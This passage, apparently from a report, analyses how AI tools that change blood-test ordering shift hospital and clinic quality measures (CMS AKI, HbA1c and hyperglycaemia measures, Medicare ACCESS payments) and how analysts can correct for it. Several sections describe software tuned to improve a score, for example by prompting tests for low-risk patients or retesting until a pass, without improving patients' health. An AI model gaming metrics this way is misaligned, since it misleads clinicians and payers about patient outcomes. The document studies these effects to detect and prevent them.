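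A steady error no longer cancels out if the laboratory method changes between a patient's two tests. The larger study included Tayside, a Scottish region that switched to a different creatinine assay in 2011. Its AKI rate was 162 per 10,000 that year and 142 the next, possibly because analysts were comparing results from one method with baselines from another.

### The American hospital measure for 2026

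The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, has turned creatinine results into a measure of hospital safety. CMS's *Hospital Harm* specification for AKI, known as CMS832v3 in its 2026 version, gives the percentage of adult inpatient stays in which the patient develops AKI of stage 2 or worse. A lower score is better. An analyst calculates it roughly as follows:

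1. Select stays of at least 48 hours that include a creatinine test after the first 48 hours.
2. Remove stays with fewer than two creatinine tests in the first 48 hours.
3. Remove stays in which creatinine rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL during those 48 hours, along with patients whose kidney function was already low and some others at extreme risk.
4. Count an event if a later creatinine is at least 1.5 times the lowest value of the previous seven days, at least twice the lowest earlier value of the stay, and above the normal range. Starting dialysis after 48 hours also counts.

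The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, explains in its *Questions and Answers* (2026) that the third step removes patients who arrive with AKI so that a hospital is not blamed for an injury that began elsewhere. Staff need two early tests to see whether creatinine is already rising. Even then, creatinine measured during an acute illness may not reflect a patient's true baseline, as the hospital group Beaumont Health warned in a comment recorded in ONC's *PCQM 756*.

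But under the rules, whether a patient is included in the measure depends partly on testing. Suppose the hypothetical patient's stay begins at midnight and staff normally test him at 6 a.m. each day.

| Creatinine tests | Result under CMS832v3 |
|---|---|
| Every morning | Counts as an event |
| Every morning except day 4 | Counts as a stay without an event |
| Every morning except day 2 | Left out: only one test in the first 48 hours |
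| Days 1 and 2 only | Left out: no test after 48 hours |
| Every morning, plus 6 p.m. on day 2 with a result of 1.2 | Left out: early rise of 0.3 mg/dL |

His kidneys follow the same course in every row. The Joint Commission gives an example that is almost as sensitive to when samples are drawn. A 57-year-old woman has a creatinine of 0.5 mg/dL 18 hours into her stay, 0.6 after 44 hours and 1.8 on the sixth day, so she counts as an event. If staff had drawn the second sample five hours later, the measure would have left her out, even though her creatinine more than tripled.

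A tool that changes test ordering can raise or lower a hospital's reported rate. In another invented example, a hospital starts with 28 events in 800 qualifying stays, a rate of 3.5%. It then installs a tool that discourages repeat tests in stable patients, much as SmartAlert does for blood counts. As a result, 300 stays no longer include enough tests to qualify. Only one of those would have had an event, because the tool is good at recognising stable patients. The hospital now reports 27 events in 500 stays, or 5.4%.

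A different tool might prompt extra creatinine tests for high-risk patients soon after admission. Suppose these tests reveal an early rise in 20 of the original 800 stays, and that creatinine would later have doubled in 10 of those 20. Excluding all 20 leaves 18 events in 780 stays. If a third tool prompted extra tests later in the stay, staff might catch eight creatinine peaks they would otherwise have missed.

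| Change in testing (invented figures) | Qualifying stays | Events | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 28 | 3.5% |
| Fewer repeat tests in stable patients | 500 | 27 | 5.4% |
| More early tests in high-risk patients | 780 | 18 | 2.3% |
| More late tests in high-risk patients | 800 | 36 | 4.5% |

Patients' health is the same in every row. The second row is a particular problem because a hospital that avoids unnecessary blood draws for stable patients would appear to be harming more people. In the third row, doctors might also use the early tests to treat patients sooner and prevent some injuries, but the score would have fallen even if they had not acted on the results.

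CMS risk-adjusts the measure for age, sex, first vital signs, early kidney function, several diagnoses and length of stay. It does not adjust for the number or timing of creatinine tests, so the adjustment cannot remove these effects. A hospital can at least report how many stays it drops at each step. In the invented example, a fall from 800 qualifying stays to 500 would be a much clearer warning than the change in the rate.

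The Joint Commission confirms that a doubling of creatinine counts as an event even if the level returns to normal before discharge and no doctor recorded AKI. This seems medically right, since Xu and colleagues found that transient and persistent AKI carried about the same risk of death in hospital. It also means that an extra test can add an event by catching a brief peak that would otherwise be missed.

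These details may soon matter to more hospitals, because in 2026 CMS proposed making the measure mandatory from the 2028 reporting year. As of May 2026 there was no national average, so a hospital had little to compare its score with except its own earlier scores. A new tool's effect on testing would distort that comparison.

### Mild cases and the death rate

The death rate among a hospital's AKI patients also depends on testing. Deaths are hard to miss, but testing affects how many patients are counted as having AKI.

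Suppose a hospital finds AKI in 100 of its 1,000 patients. Of those 100, 12 die, as do 9 of the other 900. The next year an identical group of patients arrives, and more frequent testing finds another 50 cases of mild AKI. Two of those 50 die, just as they would have without the extra tests.

| | AKI patients who die | Other patients who die | All patients who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra testing | 12 of 100 (12.0%) | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) |
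| After extra testing | 14 of 150 (9.3%) | 7 of 850 (0.8%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) |

The death rate has fallen both among patients with AKI and among patients without it, but the same number of people have died. The 50 patients had a lower risk of death than the known AKI patients but a higher risk than everyone else, so moving them into the AKI group lowers both death rates.

In the Chinese hospitals, 0.6% of patients without acute kidney injury (AKI) died, compared with 8.8% of those with it. After adjustment for age, sex, illnesses and operations, and compared with patients without AKI, the hazard of death was about 4 times as high for patients in stage 1, 6 times as high in stage 2 and 8 to 9 times as high in stage 3. Stage 1 made up two thirds of the hospital-acquired cases, and a mild case can go undetected if no test catches the creatinine peak.

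Data from the four-region study by Sawhney and colleagues allow an estimate of such an effect. In Alberta in 2014, a quarter of the people classified as having AKI or a related acute kidney disease qualified only because the analysts accepted baselines more than 90 days old. Of these people, 14.5% died within a year, compared with 24.1% of the whole group. Leaving them out would raise the one-year death rate to about 27%, so accepting the older baselines lowers it by about three percentage points without any change in care. Some of these people may have had slowly worsening chronic disease instead of a sudden injury, which is one reason the researchers recommend identifying them separately.

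The same mechanism may have contributed to a long-term trend. Sawhney and Fraser describe studies from several countries in which recorded AKI increased over the years while the death rate among AKI patients fell. They think greater recognition of mild cases may partly explain this, though they doubt that coding changes alone could account for increases of up to tenfold. Better treatment may also have contributed to the fall in the death rate. The death rate among all 1,000 patients in the invented hospital is a more reliable measure because its denominator doesn't depend on creatinine.

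### When more detection is better care

A clinician could fairly object that a tool that raises the AKI rate by prompting tests is working as it should, because finding more AKI is a good thing. *Identifying acute kidney injury in people admitted to hospital*, from England's health guidance body NICE, advises hospitals to measure creatinine on admission in people at risk and recheck it as often as each patient needs. During the Covid-19 pandemic, *Management of critically ill patients with COVID-19 in ICU*, by intensive care specialists in Wuhan, suggested testing every two days to avoid missing cases.

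There is evidence that missed cases matter. In 329 of the 370 Portuguese stays with a large enough rise outside KDIGO's time limits, doctors had prescribed at least one drug whose dose should be lower when the kidneys work poorly. Oliveira and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had adjusted the doses, but a timely result would have given doctors and pharmacists a reason to. Xu and colleagues judged that drugs might have caused about 40% of AKI cases, and a doctor who learns of the injury early can stop the drug.

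A rise in the rate of acute kidney injury may well mean that a particular tool is prompting extra tests that detect more cases. The rate can't confirm this, because it would also rise if the tool led doctors to give more drugs that harm the kidneys, or if the hospital began admitting sicker patients. To show that detection improved care, a hospital needs to know whether doctors stopped or reduced the relevant drugs after the extra tests, whether patients' kidneys recovered, and whether fewer of all admitted patients needed dialysis or died.

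Managers could also explain every result in the tool's favour by attributing a rise in AKI to better detection and a fall to better health. A hospital can guard against this by estimating in advance how much extra testing could raise the AKI rate. For example, if its patients have creatinine tests on about 41% of days and the Chinese detection curve applies to them, even perfect detection should raise the hospital-acquired rate among those patients by no more than about a third.

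## Measures of glucose control

The main American diabetes measure counts a patient with no HbA1c result as a failure, whereas the American hospital measure of acute kidney injury (AKI) excludes patients with too few creatinine tests. Counting untested patients as failures stops a clinic from improving its diabetes score by leaving its sickest patients untested. An AI tool can still change the score without changing anyone's health, because the score depends on how many patients are tested and on which result is each patient's most recent.

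### Counting untested patients as failures

The 2026 version of the 9% measure described earlier is CMS122v14. Under the National Committee for Quality Assurance's *Diabetes* specification, the measure covers only patients who had a visit during the year and uses each patient's most recent result from that year. A lower score is better, and it has no risk adjustment.

The table applies this rule to the invented clinic of 1,000 patients, where 20% are above 9% in every row.

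| Testing pattern | Tested and above 9% | No result | Tested-only rate | CMS122 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of each group | 140 | 300 | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Tool A | 156 | 340 | 23.6% | 49.6% |
| Tool B | 124 | 260 | 16.8% | 38.4% |

All three scores are far above the true rate because most of the untested patients are well controlled. With even testing, 240 of the 300 patients without a result are at or below 9%, and they account for the whole 24-point excess. The gap between the two tools has grown from about 7 points to 11.2. Of that gap, 8.0 points come from the difference in how many patients have no result and 3.2 from the difference in how many had a high result.

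The score works out as:

score = 1 − (share tested × share of tested patients at or below 9%)

With even testing, the clinic's score is 1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 0.44. The score therefore depends partly on the testing rate. If the clinic tested everybody, its score would fall from 44.0% to 20.0% with no change in treatment.

The rule does fix a serious fault in the tested-only rate. Suppose the clinic initially tests both risk groups evenly and has enough staff for 100 extra tests, which it can give to either group.

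| Extra tests | New patients found above 9% | Tested-only rate | CMS122 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| 100 low-risk patients | 10 | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| 100 high-risk patients | 35 | 21.9% | 37.5% |

The clinic's tested-only rate gets worse when it seeks out the patients most likely to need help. Its CMS122 score improves whichever group it tests, because an untested patient already counts as a failure and a high result can't make the score worse. But the score improves more when the clinic tests low-risk patients, who usually pass. Software tuned to improve the CMS122 score would still tend to send its reminders to low-risk patients first, even though testing the high-risk group finds 25 more people above 9%.

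Even with the rule, the score can move in the opposite direction from patients' actual glucose control. In the earlier example where Tool A brought 20 high-risk patients under control, the clinic's CMS122 score would be 47.8%, which is 3.8 points worse than before the tool was introduced. In the example where the share of high-risk patients above 9% rose to 40% under Tool B, the score would be 39.4%, an apparent improvement of 4.6 points.

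Treatment has little effect on the score. If the clinic kept testing 70% of each group and brought those same 20 patients under control, 14 of them would have a test showing the improvement, and the score would fall by 1.4 points. Testing 18 more patients picked at random would lower it by about as much.

A clinician could still reasonably defend the rule. The American Diabetes Association, whose advice the specification cites, recommends testing at least twice a year even for patients who are stable and meeting their goals. Someone who goes a whole year without a test has missed recommended care, so a score that combines monitoring with control is a fair way to judge a clinic. But the score is poor evidence of whether an AI tool lowered anyone's glucose unless the clinic also reports the two parts. For example, a clinic with a score of 44.0% could report that 30.0% of patients had no result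 and 14.0% were above 9%.

### Visits and missing paperwork

Patients enter the CMS122 denominator by having a visit, so a tool that changes who has a visit can change the score before anyone orders a test. Telehealth visits qualify, and the National Committee for Quality Assurance added eight billing codes to the list of telephone visits for 2026. Suppose an AI assistant arranges phone appointments for 50 people with diabetes who would otherwise have had no contact with the clinic that year, and none of them then has blood taken. The clinic now has 490 failures among 1,050 patients, and its score rises from 44.0% to 46.7%, even though the calls may have helped those 50 people.

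A result can also be missing because it never reached the right field of the clinic's record. If 60 of the clinic's 300 "untested" patients had had an HbA1c test elsewhere, and they were typical of the clinic, 48 of them would be at or below 9%. Software that found those results and filed them correctly would lower the score from 44.0% to 39.2% without any new blood tests or prescriptions. This correction would be worthwhile because it makes the record more accurate, but someone comparing the scores before and after could easily credit the software with better glucose control.

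An evaluator can separate these cases without statistical modelling by counting how many patients entered the denominator, how many had a test anywhere and how many of those results came from outside.

### When the last test happens

A patient with several results in a year is classified by the last one. Suppose someone's HbA1c is 8.6% in June and 9.4% by December. The patient passes if tested only in June but fails if tested again in December, although the December test is the one that would alert a doctor to the problem.

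The people who decide when to test may know roughly what the result will be. HbA1c reflects average glucose, so software with access to a patient's home readings could predict when the next result is likely to be below 9%. A tool that prompted tests at those times would raise the pass rate, though the timing might have an innocent reason, such as giving a new drug time to work.

Chance also affects the result, because repeat tests on the same person rarely agree exactly. They differ partly because of the analyser and partly because of small changes in the body. Suppose a patient's true HbA1c is steady at 9.2% and test results vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so about two thirds fall between 8.9% and 9.5%. The patient should fail the measure, but a single test will be at or below 9.0%, and so pass, about 25% of the time.

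Now suppose the clinic repeats the test after a failure, up to three tests in all, and stops as soon as the patient passes. The patient has a 25% chance of passing the first test, a 19% chance of failing once and then passing, and a 14% chance of failing twice and then passing, for a total of 58%. The passing result is the one that counts because it is the most recent of the year.

Extra tests raise the chance of a pass only because the clinic stops testing once the patient passes. If the clinic tested the same patient three times on fixed dates, only the last result would count, and the chance of a pass would still be 25%.

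Across a whole clinic, single tests can give roughly the right number of patients above 9% because errors in the two directions offset each other. Suppose 100 patients have a true level of 9.2% and another 100 have a true level of 8.8%. With one test each, about 75 of the patients at 9.2% test above 9%, and so do about 25 of those at 8.8%. The total of 100 matches the number who are truly above 9%. If the clinic retests only the patients who test above 9%, up to three tests each, about 42 patients at 9.2% and 2 at 8.8% still test above it. The measured number of poorly controlled patients falls from 100 to about 44 without any change in their glucose.

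The size of this effect depends heavily on how much results vary. The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, so the table shows the same patient with smaller and larger values.

| Standard deviation of repeat results | Passes one test | Passes at least one of up to three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 2% | 7% |
| 0.2 points | 16% | 40% |
| 0.3 points | 25% | 58% |
| 0.4 points | 31% | 67% |

The laboratory limits described earlier give a rough idea of which row is realistic. A standard deviation of 0.3 is 3.3% of 9.2. A laboratory with that much random error would meet the federal 8% limit for HbA1c about 99% of the time, but it would miss the stricter 6% limit on about one sample in 15. A good laboratory's random error should therefore be below 0.3, although the patient's natural variation adds to it. For repeat tests in one well-run laboratory, 0.2 is probably more realistic. A spread of 0.3 or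 more is more plausible if the tests come from different laboratories or from bedside devices.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but some are not. If the analyser reads 0.2 points high all month, or if a patient's red blood cells live for an unusually short time, every repeat test carries the same error, so retesting is less likely to produce a different result.

None of the studies described here shows clinics retesting patients in order to get them below a threshold, but ordinary care can produce a similar pattern. A doctor who sees a result of 9.2% will often change the treatment and retest within a few months, while a patient at 8.8% may wait much longer. Many of the later results below 9% will reflect real improvement. An AI tool that reminds doctors to retest everyone above 9%, and stops reminding them once a patient's result falls below it, would strengthen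 this pattern, and the clinic would need some way to tell how much of its improvement came from treatment.

One useful check is to compare how soon patients are retested after results just above and just below 9%. If a patient with a 9.2% is retested within two weeks and passes, the pass is more likely due to luck than to treatment, which has hardly had time to affect a three-month average. A clinic could also retest a random sample of the patients who have just passed. If many of them were then above 9%, the clinic would know that its score had made glucose control look better than it was.

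A clinic that wants a low score also has a reason to avoid retesting patients who have passed, even though the recommendation is to test stable patients at least twice a year. If a patient's true level is 8.8% and the spread is again 0.3, another test has a 25% chance of turning a pass into a failure.

### Paying for results under ACCESS

Since 5 July 2026, Medicare's Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) programme has paid some organisations based on their patients' outcomes, including HbA1c results. The programme is voluntary and due to run for ten years. It pays for care that relies on technology. CMS's *Request for Applications* describes this care as including AI-assisted support for clinicians and software that treats patients under a clinician's supervision. About 160 organisations were taking part by September, according to Hospice News' *CMS Adds New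 Chronic Condition Options to ACCESS Model* (2026). Some of them may use software that also helps decide when patients have their blood taken.

Diabetes belongs to a track for heart, kidney and metabolic conditions. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the maximum payment in this track at $420 for a patient's first year and $210 for a follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% of that amount and the patient owes the rest. CMS holds back half of Medicare's share until the year's results are in. The document's rules apply until the end of 2027.

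A patient with diabetes meets the HbA1c target in one of two ways. The final result can be below 7.5%, or it can be at least one percentage point lower than the baseline. The timing rules are as follows:

- The organisation must submit a baseline within 60 days of the patient joining, and the result may be up to a year old when it does so.
- It may submit the final result from 90 days before day 365, which is day 275, and no later than day 425.
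- If the patient meets the target in an early report, later worsening does not undo the success.
- If the organisation submits no valid final result in time, the patient counts as a failure.

The last of these rules closes the most obvious loophole, which is to leave patients who are doing badly untested. An organisation also can't drop these patients from the calculation by losing touch with them, because patients who leave or lose contact stay in the denominator unless they move out of the service area or become ineligible. Omitting the baseline doesn't help either, because CMS then removes the patient from the programme and the organisation may not treat that person under it.

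CMS also bars patients from reporting their own HbA1c and requires the organisation to record each value's source, date and method. Blood pressure and weight results can be no more than 15 days old when submitted, which leaves much less room to choose a favourable moment than the one-year limit for HbA1c does.

That one-year limit allows a fairly wide choice of baseline. For example, a patient might have an HbA1c of 9.4% about 300 days before joining. Treatment from another doctor then lowers it, and it is 8.6% on day 10, 8.3% on day 280 and 8.8% on day 400. The 9.4% result is still a valid baseline if the organisation submits it promptly.

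| Baseline | Final result | Change | HbA1c target met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4%, before joining | 8.3%, day 280 | Down 1.1 | Yes |
| 9.4%, before joining | 8.8%, day 400 | Down 0.6 | No |
| 8.6%, day 10 | 8.3%, day 280 | Down 0.3 | No |
| 8.6%, day 10 | 8.8%, day 400 | Up 0.2 | No |

Only one of the four combinations succeeds, and most of its 1.1-point fall happened before the organisation had done anything. An organisation might use the old result just because it was on file and spared the patient a blood test, and CMS presumably allows it for that reason. But if many patients join soon after a bad result, some of their improvement will be recovery that had already begun.

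The final report can also come at any time in a 150-day period. An organisation could test a patient around day 275, submit the result if it meets the target and test again later if it does not. This is retesting until a pass, as in the CMS122 example, except that a later failing result cannot replace the pass. With a spread of 0.3 points, a patient whose true level is 7.7% has a 25% chance of getting below 7.5% on one test and a 58% chance of doing so at least once in three tests.

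Random error is much less likely to produce a one-point fall. If a patient's true level stays at 8.5% all year, and the organisation uses one baseline test and one final test, the final result will be at least a point lower less than 1% of the time. Even if the organisation had three results at each end and picked the highest baseline and the lowest final result, it would show a fall that large only about 6% of the time. Requiring a large change therefore protects well against random error, but it doesn't exclude a real fall that happened before the patient joined.

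A change in how HbA1c is measured could matter more. CMS requires a laboratory-validated HbA1c when the baseline is used to establish that a patient has diabetes, but accepts simple bedside devices for later monitoring. If a device reads 0.2 points lower than the laboratory did, a true fall of 0.8 becomes a measured fall of 1.0. This error is the same for every patient who switches from the laboratory test to the device, so testing more patients will not reduce it.

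### Gaps in the ACCESS timing rules

The age limit for HbA1c applies to both baseline and final results, and the payment rules do not appear to set a separate earliest date for drawing the final sample. Read literally, the rules would let an organisation submit on day 275 a result from any time in the previous year, including before the patient joined. A single test at 7.2% could then serve as both the baseline and the final result. CMS is very unlikely to have intended this, and it may well have a way to reject such a submission. A rule requiring the final sample to come from the last 90 days of care, for example, would remove the doubt.

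The original *Request for Applications* was stricter about early success. It required final results even for patients who had already met their targets, so that CMS could check that the improvement lasted to the end of the year. Under the later payment rules, an organisation that wants to continue billing after an early success must still treat the patient and keep reporting. CMS will use those later values for monitoring and evaluation, but not to reverse its finding that the patient met the target.

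If organisations submitted many successes around day 275 and those patients were often back above the target in the day 365 reports, CMS would have evidence that early reporting was picking out temporary lows. HbA1c is harder to follow during the year than blood pressure and weight, because organisations report it only at the start and end of the year and report the other two every quarter.

A patient counts as a success only by meeting every required target, including those for blood pressure and weight, so a lucky HbA1c result does not make the patient a success if their blood pressure is still too high. An organisation receives full payment if at least 50% of its patients succeed. Below 50%, the formula in the *Request for Applications* reduces the payment in proportion, but never to less than half the full amount.

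Suppose 200 patients complete their first year in the diabetes track. Medicare's full share is $336 each, or $67,200 in total. If 80 of them succeed, the organisation has reached 40%, which is four fifths of the 50% threshold, so it receives four fifths of the full share, or $53,760. Each further success adds $672 until the organisation reaches 100, after which more successes add nothing. Organisations somewhat short of the threshold therefore have the strongest incentive to find a favourable test date, while those comfortably above it have none.

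None of this shows that anyone has exploited the rules. The first patients joined in July 2026, so their final HbA1c reports, the first under the programme, are due between April and September 2027. CMS can audit organisations at random or because their data look unusual, and it can recover payments for values they cannot substantiate. It also plans to compare patients in the programme with a randomised control group.

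The HbA1c rules seem to have been stable so far. In March, CMS repeated the targets in its slides for the *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026) and promised a further paper on scoring and exclusions, which could settle some of the open points. As of 18 May, the change log for CMS's draft reporting software (CMS, 2026) lists no change to the reporting dates. An expansion announced in September adds conditions such as heart failure and lung disease from spring 2027. The details could matter well beyond Medicare, since Mondaq's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions* reports that health plans covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt similar outcome-based payments.

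### High glucose in hospital

HbA1c changes too slowly to show how well a hospital manages glucose during a stay of a few days. CMS uses ordinary glucose tests instead. The 2026 version of its measure of severe hyperglycaemia (very high blood glucose) is CMS871v5. CMS divides the days with a hyperglycaemic event by the eligible days in hospital, and a lower figure is better.

A day counts as an event if the patient has a glucose result above 300 mg/dL, or if the patient has no glucose result that day but had a result of 200 mg/dL or more on each of the two previous days. CMS thus treats a missing result as a failure only when earlier results gave staff a strong reason to test again. Any other untested day counts as a day without an event.

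The measure covers at most the first ten days of a stay. Day 1 is not eligible, because high glucose then may reflect care before admission, but day 1 can be one of the two high days that make a later gap in testing count as an event. The measure uses results from laboratory tests, bedside tests and continuous sensors.

An invented patient with diabetes stays for exactly five days. If glucose were tested every day, the highest results on days 1 to 5 would be 220, 240, 190, 180 and 170 mg/dL. Days 2 to 5 are eligible.

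| Days with a glucose test | Event days |
|---|---|
| Every day | 0 of 4 |
| Every day except day 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Every day except day 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Every day except days 3 and 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Every day except days 2 and 3 | 0 of 4 |

Missing the test on day 3 counts as an event because the patient had high results on both previous days. If staff also miss the day 2 test, there is no event, since the record no longer shows two high days in a row, and the hospital gets a better figure by testing less. This case is unusual, and a hospital would have to neglect a patient with high glucose to benefit from it. But it shows that a rule that uses earlier results to decide whether a missing test counts as a failure depends on staff having run those earlier tests.

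The days are 24-hour periods counted from the patient's arrival, so the hour of a test also matters. eCQM Issue Tracker's *Hospital Harm Severe Hyperglycemia Numerator Status* (2024), a page on the official forum for electronic quality measure questions, describes a case from Hartford HealthCare under an earlier version of the measure. A patient arrived at 12:32 on 28 September and had results of 227 and 205 that afternoon. The next results were 243 at 11:42 on 29 September and 98 early on 30 September. Staff did not test glucose on 1 October, and the hospital found that its software was counting an event.

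The reply was that the patient probably shouldn't have counted as an event. All three high results fell within the first 24 hours, which count as one day, and the only result on day 2 was 98. If the patient had arrived an hour earlier, the 243 would have fallen on day 2. Days 1 and 2 would then each have included a result of at least 200, and a third day without a test would have counted as an event. An AI tool that moved a glucose test by an hour could have the same effect.

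More testing can raise the event rate as well as lower it. Glucose can vary widely within a day, especially after meals, so a patient with a result of 180 before breakfast may briefly exceed 300 after lunch. A tool that prompts an extra test after lunch will find some of these peaks. A continuous sensor would find nearly all of them and leave few untested days, so a hospital that introduced sensors could record more events for high glucose and fewer for untested days.

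Testing also affects which stays the measure includes. A stay qualifies if the patient has a diagnosis of diabetes, receives insulin or another glucose-lowering drug, or has at least one glucose result of 200 mg/dL or more. A single test can therefore add the stay of a patient with no history of diabetes, such as someone whose glucose has risen because of steroids.

Suppose a hospital has 200 event days among 4,000 eligible days, a rate of 5.0%. It installs a tool that prompts glucose tests for patients on steroids, and 100 more patients qualify for the measure only because these tests show a result between 200 and 300. They add 400 eligible days but only 4 event days. The rate falls to 204 in 4,400, or 4.6%, although everyone's glucose is the same as before. If the extra tests had also found many peaks above 300, the rate could have risen instead. CMS does not risk-adjust the measure, so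 the calculation does not account for the addition of these milder cases.

A hospital can learn more by reporting event days with results above 300 separately from those with missed tests. A fall in missed tests shows that staff are checking high-risk patients more reliably, which is worthwhile in itself. A fall in results above 300 is better evidence that glucose control has improved, if staff tested the same kinds of patients as often as before and at similar times of day.

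## Correcting for selective testing with recorded data

A clinic whose testing has shifted can try to estimate from its records the rate it would have found if testing had been even. Methods range from deleting surplus results to modelling patients' visits, doctors' orders and test values together. Each method replaces missing information with an assumption, and more elaborate methods are not always safer.

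### Thinning to a common schedule

Thinning makes two periods comparable by discarding results. Suppose a ward measured creatinine once each morning until an AI tool began prompting a second test in the evening. The analyst picks a schedule that fits both periods, such as the first result after 5 a.m. each day, discards all other results and recalculates the AKI rate for each period.

A patient in the later period might have a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL at 6 a.m., 1.2 at 6 p.m. and 1.1 the next morning. The evening result shows a rise of 0.3, which counts as AKI. Thinning removes that result, leaving a rise of only 0.2, so the patient no longer counts as a case. The injury may have been real, so the thinned rate is a poor estimate of how many patients had AKI. But testing on the old schedule would have missed the same injury, so thinning makes the comparison between the periods fairer.

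The rule has to select results by time, not by value. If the analyst kept the highest result of each day, days with two tests would still be more likely to show a high value than days with one.

Thinning cannot add tests that were never done. If the ward used to test patients on three days out of six and the tool leads to daily tests, thinning to one test a day deletes nothing. The analyst could instead delete half of the later results at random. For the invented man whose creatinine peaked on day 4, 17 of the 20 possible three-day schedules would still show AKI. But doctors in the earlier period probably tested him on days when he looked ill, which would catch more peaks than testing on random days. If so, random deletion would make the later period miss more cases than the earlier one did, and the tool would look better than it was.

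At the diabetes clinic, keeping one HbA1c result per patient leaves Tool A's rate at 23.6%, because the bias comes from which patients have a result at all. The clinic could instead keep a random 200 of its 360 tested high-risk patients, which would discard 160 valid results but leave both risk groups with results for 50% of their members. It would then expect 70 high-risk and 30 low-risk patients above 9% among the remaining 500, which is the true rate of 20%.

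### Weighting patients by their chance of a test

Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer without discarding anyone. It gives more weight to tested patients who were less likely to be tested. Under Tool A, high-risk patients had a 90% chance of being tested, so each tested high-risk patient counts as 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11 patients. Low-risk patients had a 50% chance, so each tested low-risk patient counts as 1 ÷ 0.5, or two patients.

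| Risk group | Tested | Above 9% among the tested | Weight | Patients after weighting | Above 9% after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 360 | 126 | 1.11 | 400 | 140 |
| Low | 300 | 30 | 2 | 600 | 60 |
| Both | 660 | 156 | – | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) |

In a real clinic, nobody knows each patient's chance of being tested in advance, so an analyst has to estimate it. The analyst lists everyone who was eligible, fits a model that predicts who had a test from information recorded before the decision, and weights each tested patient by the inverse of their predicted chance. The weighted patients should then resemble the whole eligible group in age, earlier HbA1c and other characteristics, though the analyst can only check those that were recorded.

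Jethani, Puli and colleagues (2022), in *New-Onset Diabetes Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography*, applied the method to HbA1c testing in New York. They had trained a neural network to spot undiagnosed diabetes from an electrocardiogram (ECG). They could check it only on outpatients who had both an ECG and an HbA1c test, which happened in 1.0% of about 2.5 million encounters. They therefore used a second model to estimate each patient's chance of having both tests from age, diagnoses, drugs and earlier results, and weighted the patients accordingly.

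The network flagged 36,355 of the 95,629 patients who had an ECG but no HbA1c test. Jethani and colleagues used the weighted results to estimate that 14.8% of those flagged, or about 5,380 people, had diabetes. This estimate depends on the assumption that results are missing at random, with no unrecorded influence on both testing and HbA1c.

In the clinic example, this assumption fails if low-risk patients above 9% tend to avoid blood tests. Suppose only 25% of them are tested, while the testing rate for the whole low-risk group is still 50%. The clinic then has results for 15 of the 60 poorly controlled low-risk patients and for 285 of the other 540. Each tested low-risk patient still has a weight of two, so the 15 count as 30. Adding the 140 poorly controlled high-risk patients gives an estimate of 170 in 1,000, or 17%.

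The unweighted rate would have been 141 of 660, or 21.4%, which is closer to the truth because two biases partly cancelled and weighting removed only one of them. The analyst could not have detected this from the clinic's table of risk groups and results.

### Using the tool's own log

The tool's log might contain the missing explanation. Suppose Tool A issued no prompt for low-risk patients who often missed visits, in order to save appointments, and those patients were also more likely to have high glucose. The logged recommendations would split the 600 low-risk patients as follows.

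| Tool A's recommendation | Low-risk patients | Tested | Above 9% among the tested | Weight | Above 9% after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 300 | 240 | 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| No prompt | 300 | 60 | 11 | 5 | 55 |

The 300 tests and 15 high results are the same as before, but the analyst now gives more weight to the patients the tool passed over, which returns the estimate for the group to 60. Adding the 140 high-risk patients brings the clinic's rate back to 20%.

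The weighting model should therefore include both the tool's score and its recommendation at the time of the decision whether to order the test, because doctors may respond to a high score even when it is below the threshold for a prompt. The log also has to cover patients for whom the tool recommended nothing, and it should record the software version, since an update can change how scores lead to tests. A hospital should ask for all this in its contract, because if the vendor saves only the alerts it displayed, there will be no record of the tool's output for patients without alerts, who are needed for comparison. Doctors may ignore a prompt for reasons they don't record, and even a complete log will not contain these.

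### Patients with almost no chance of a test

Weighting also requires every kind of patient to have a reasonable chance of being tested. If Tool A became so strict that only 1% of low-risk patients were tested, the clinic would have six low-risk results, each standing for 100 patients. There is a 53% chance that none of the six is above 9%, which would give an estimated rate of 14%, and a 35% chance that exactly one is, which would give 24%. If two or more are, the estimate would be at least 34%, so the clinic could not get an estimate of 20% in any of these cases.

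Analysts often cap the largest weights to prevent such swings. With a cap of 20, the six patients would stand for 120 people instead of 600, and the two most likely estimates would be 26.9% and 30.8%. These estimates are closer together, but both are much too high because the cap removes most of the correction.

Jethani and colleagues limited their estimated probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98, so no patient's weight could exceed 50. If only 1% of encounters include both tests, the weights should average about 100, which suggests that this cap was too tight. Reassuringly, widening the range to 0.005–0.995 did not significantly change their results.

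If the tool blocked all tests for low-risk patients, there would be no results from them to weight. Coulombe, Moodie and colleagues (2022) deal with the same problem in records of patients on antidepressants in *Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules in Longitudinal Studies with Covariate-Driven Observation Times*. They advise leaving out times when a patient had no chance of being observed, because the analysis would otherwise extrapolate to periods without data. The clinic would then publish a rate for high-risk patients only and label it clearly.

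### Weighting repeated tests

Patients in hospital may have many creatinine tests, so an analyst needs to model how often they have them and not just whether they have one. Inverse intensity weighting does this. The intensity is the rate at which a patient has tests at a given moment, and the usual model is:

intensity for patient i at time t = λ₀(t) × exp(γ · Zᵢ(t))

Here λ₀(t) is a baseline rate that everyone shares, Zᵢ(t) is the set of recorded facts that affect testing, and γ measures how strongly each fact does so. The baseline is the same for everyone, so it drops out of the weight:

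weight = 1 ÷ exp(γ · Zᵢ(t))

Suppose a ward has 100 high-risk patients with a steady creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL and 100 others with a steady 1.0. Staff test each high-risk patient three times and each of the others once. The average of all 400 results is 1.45, although the average across the 200 patients is 1.30. In the model, exp(γ) is 3 for high-risk patients, so each of their results has a weight of one third. Their 300 results then count as 100, and the weighted average is 1.30.

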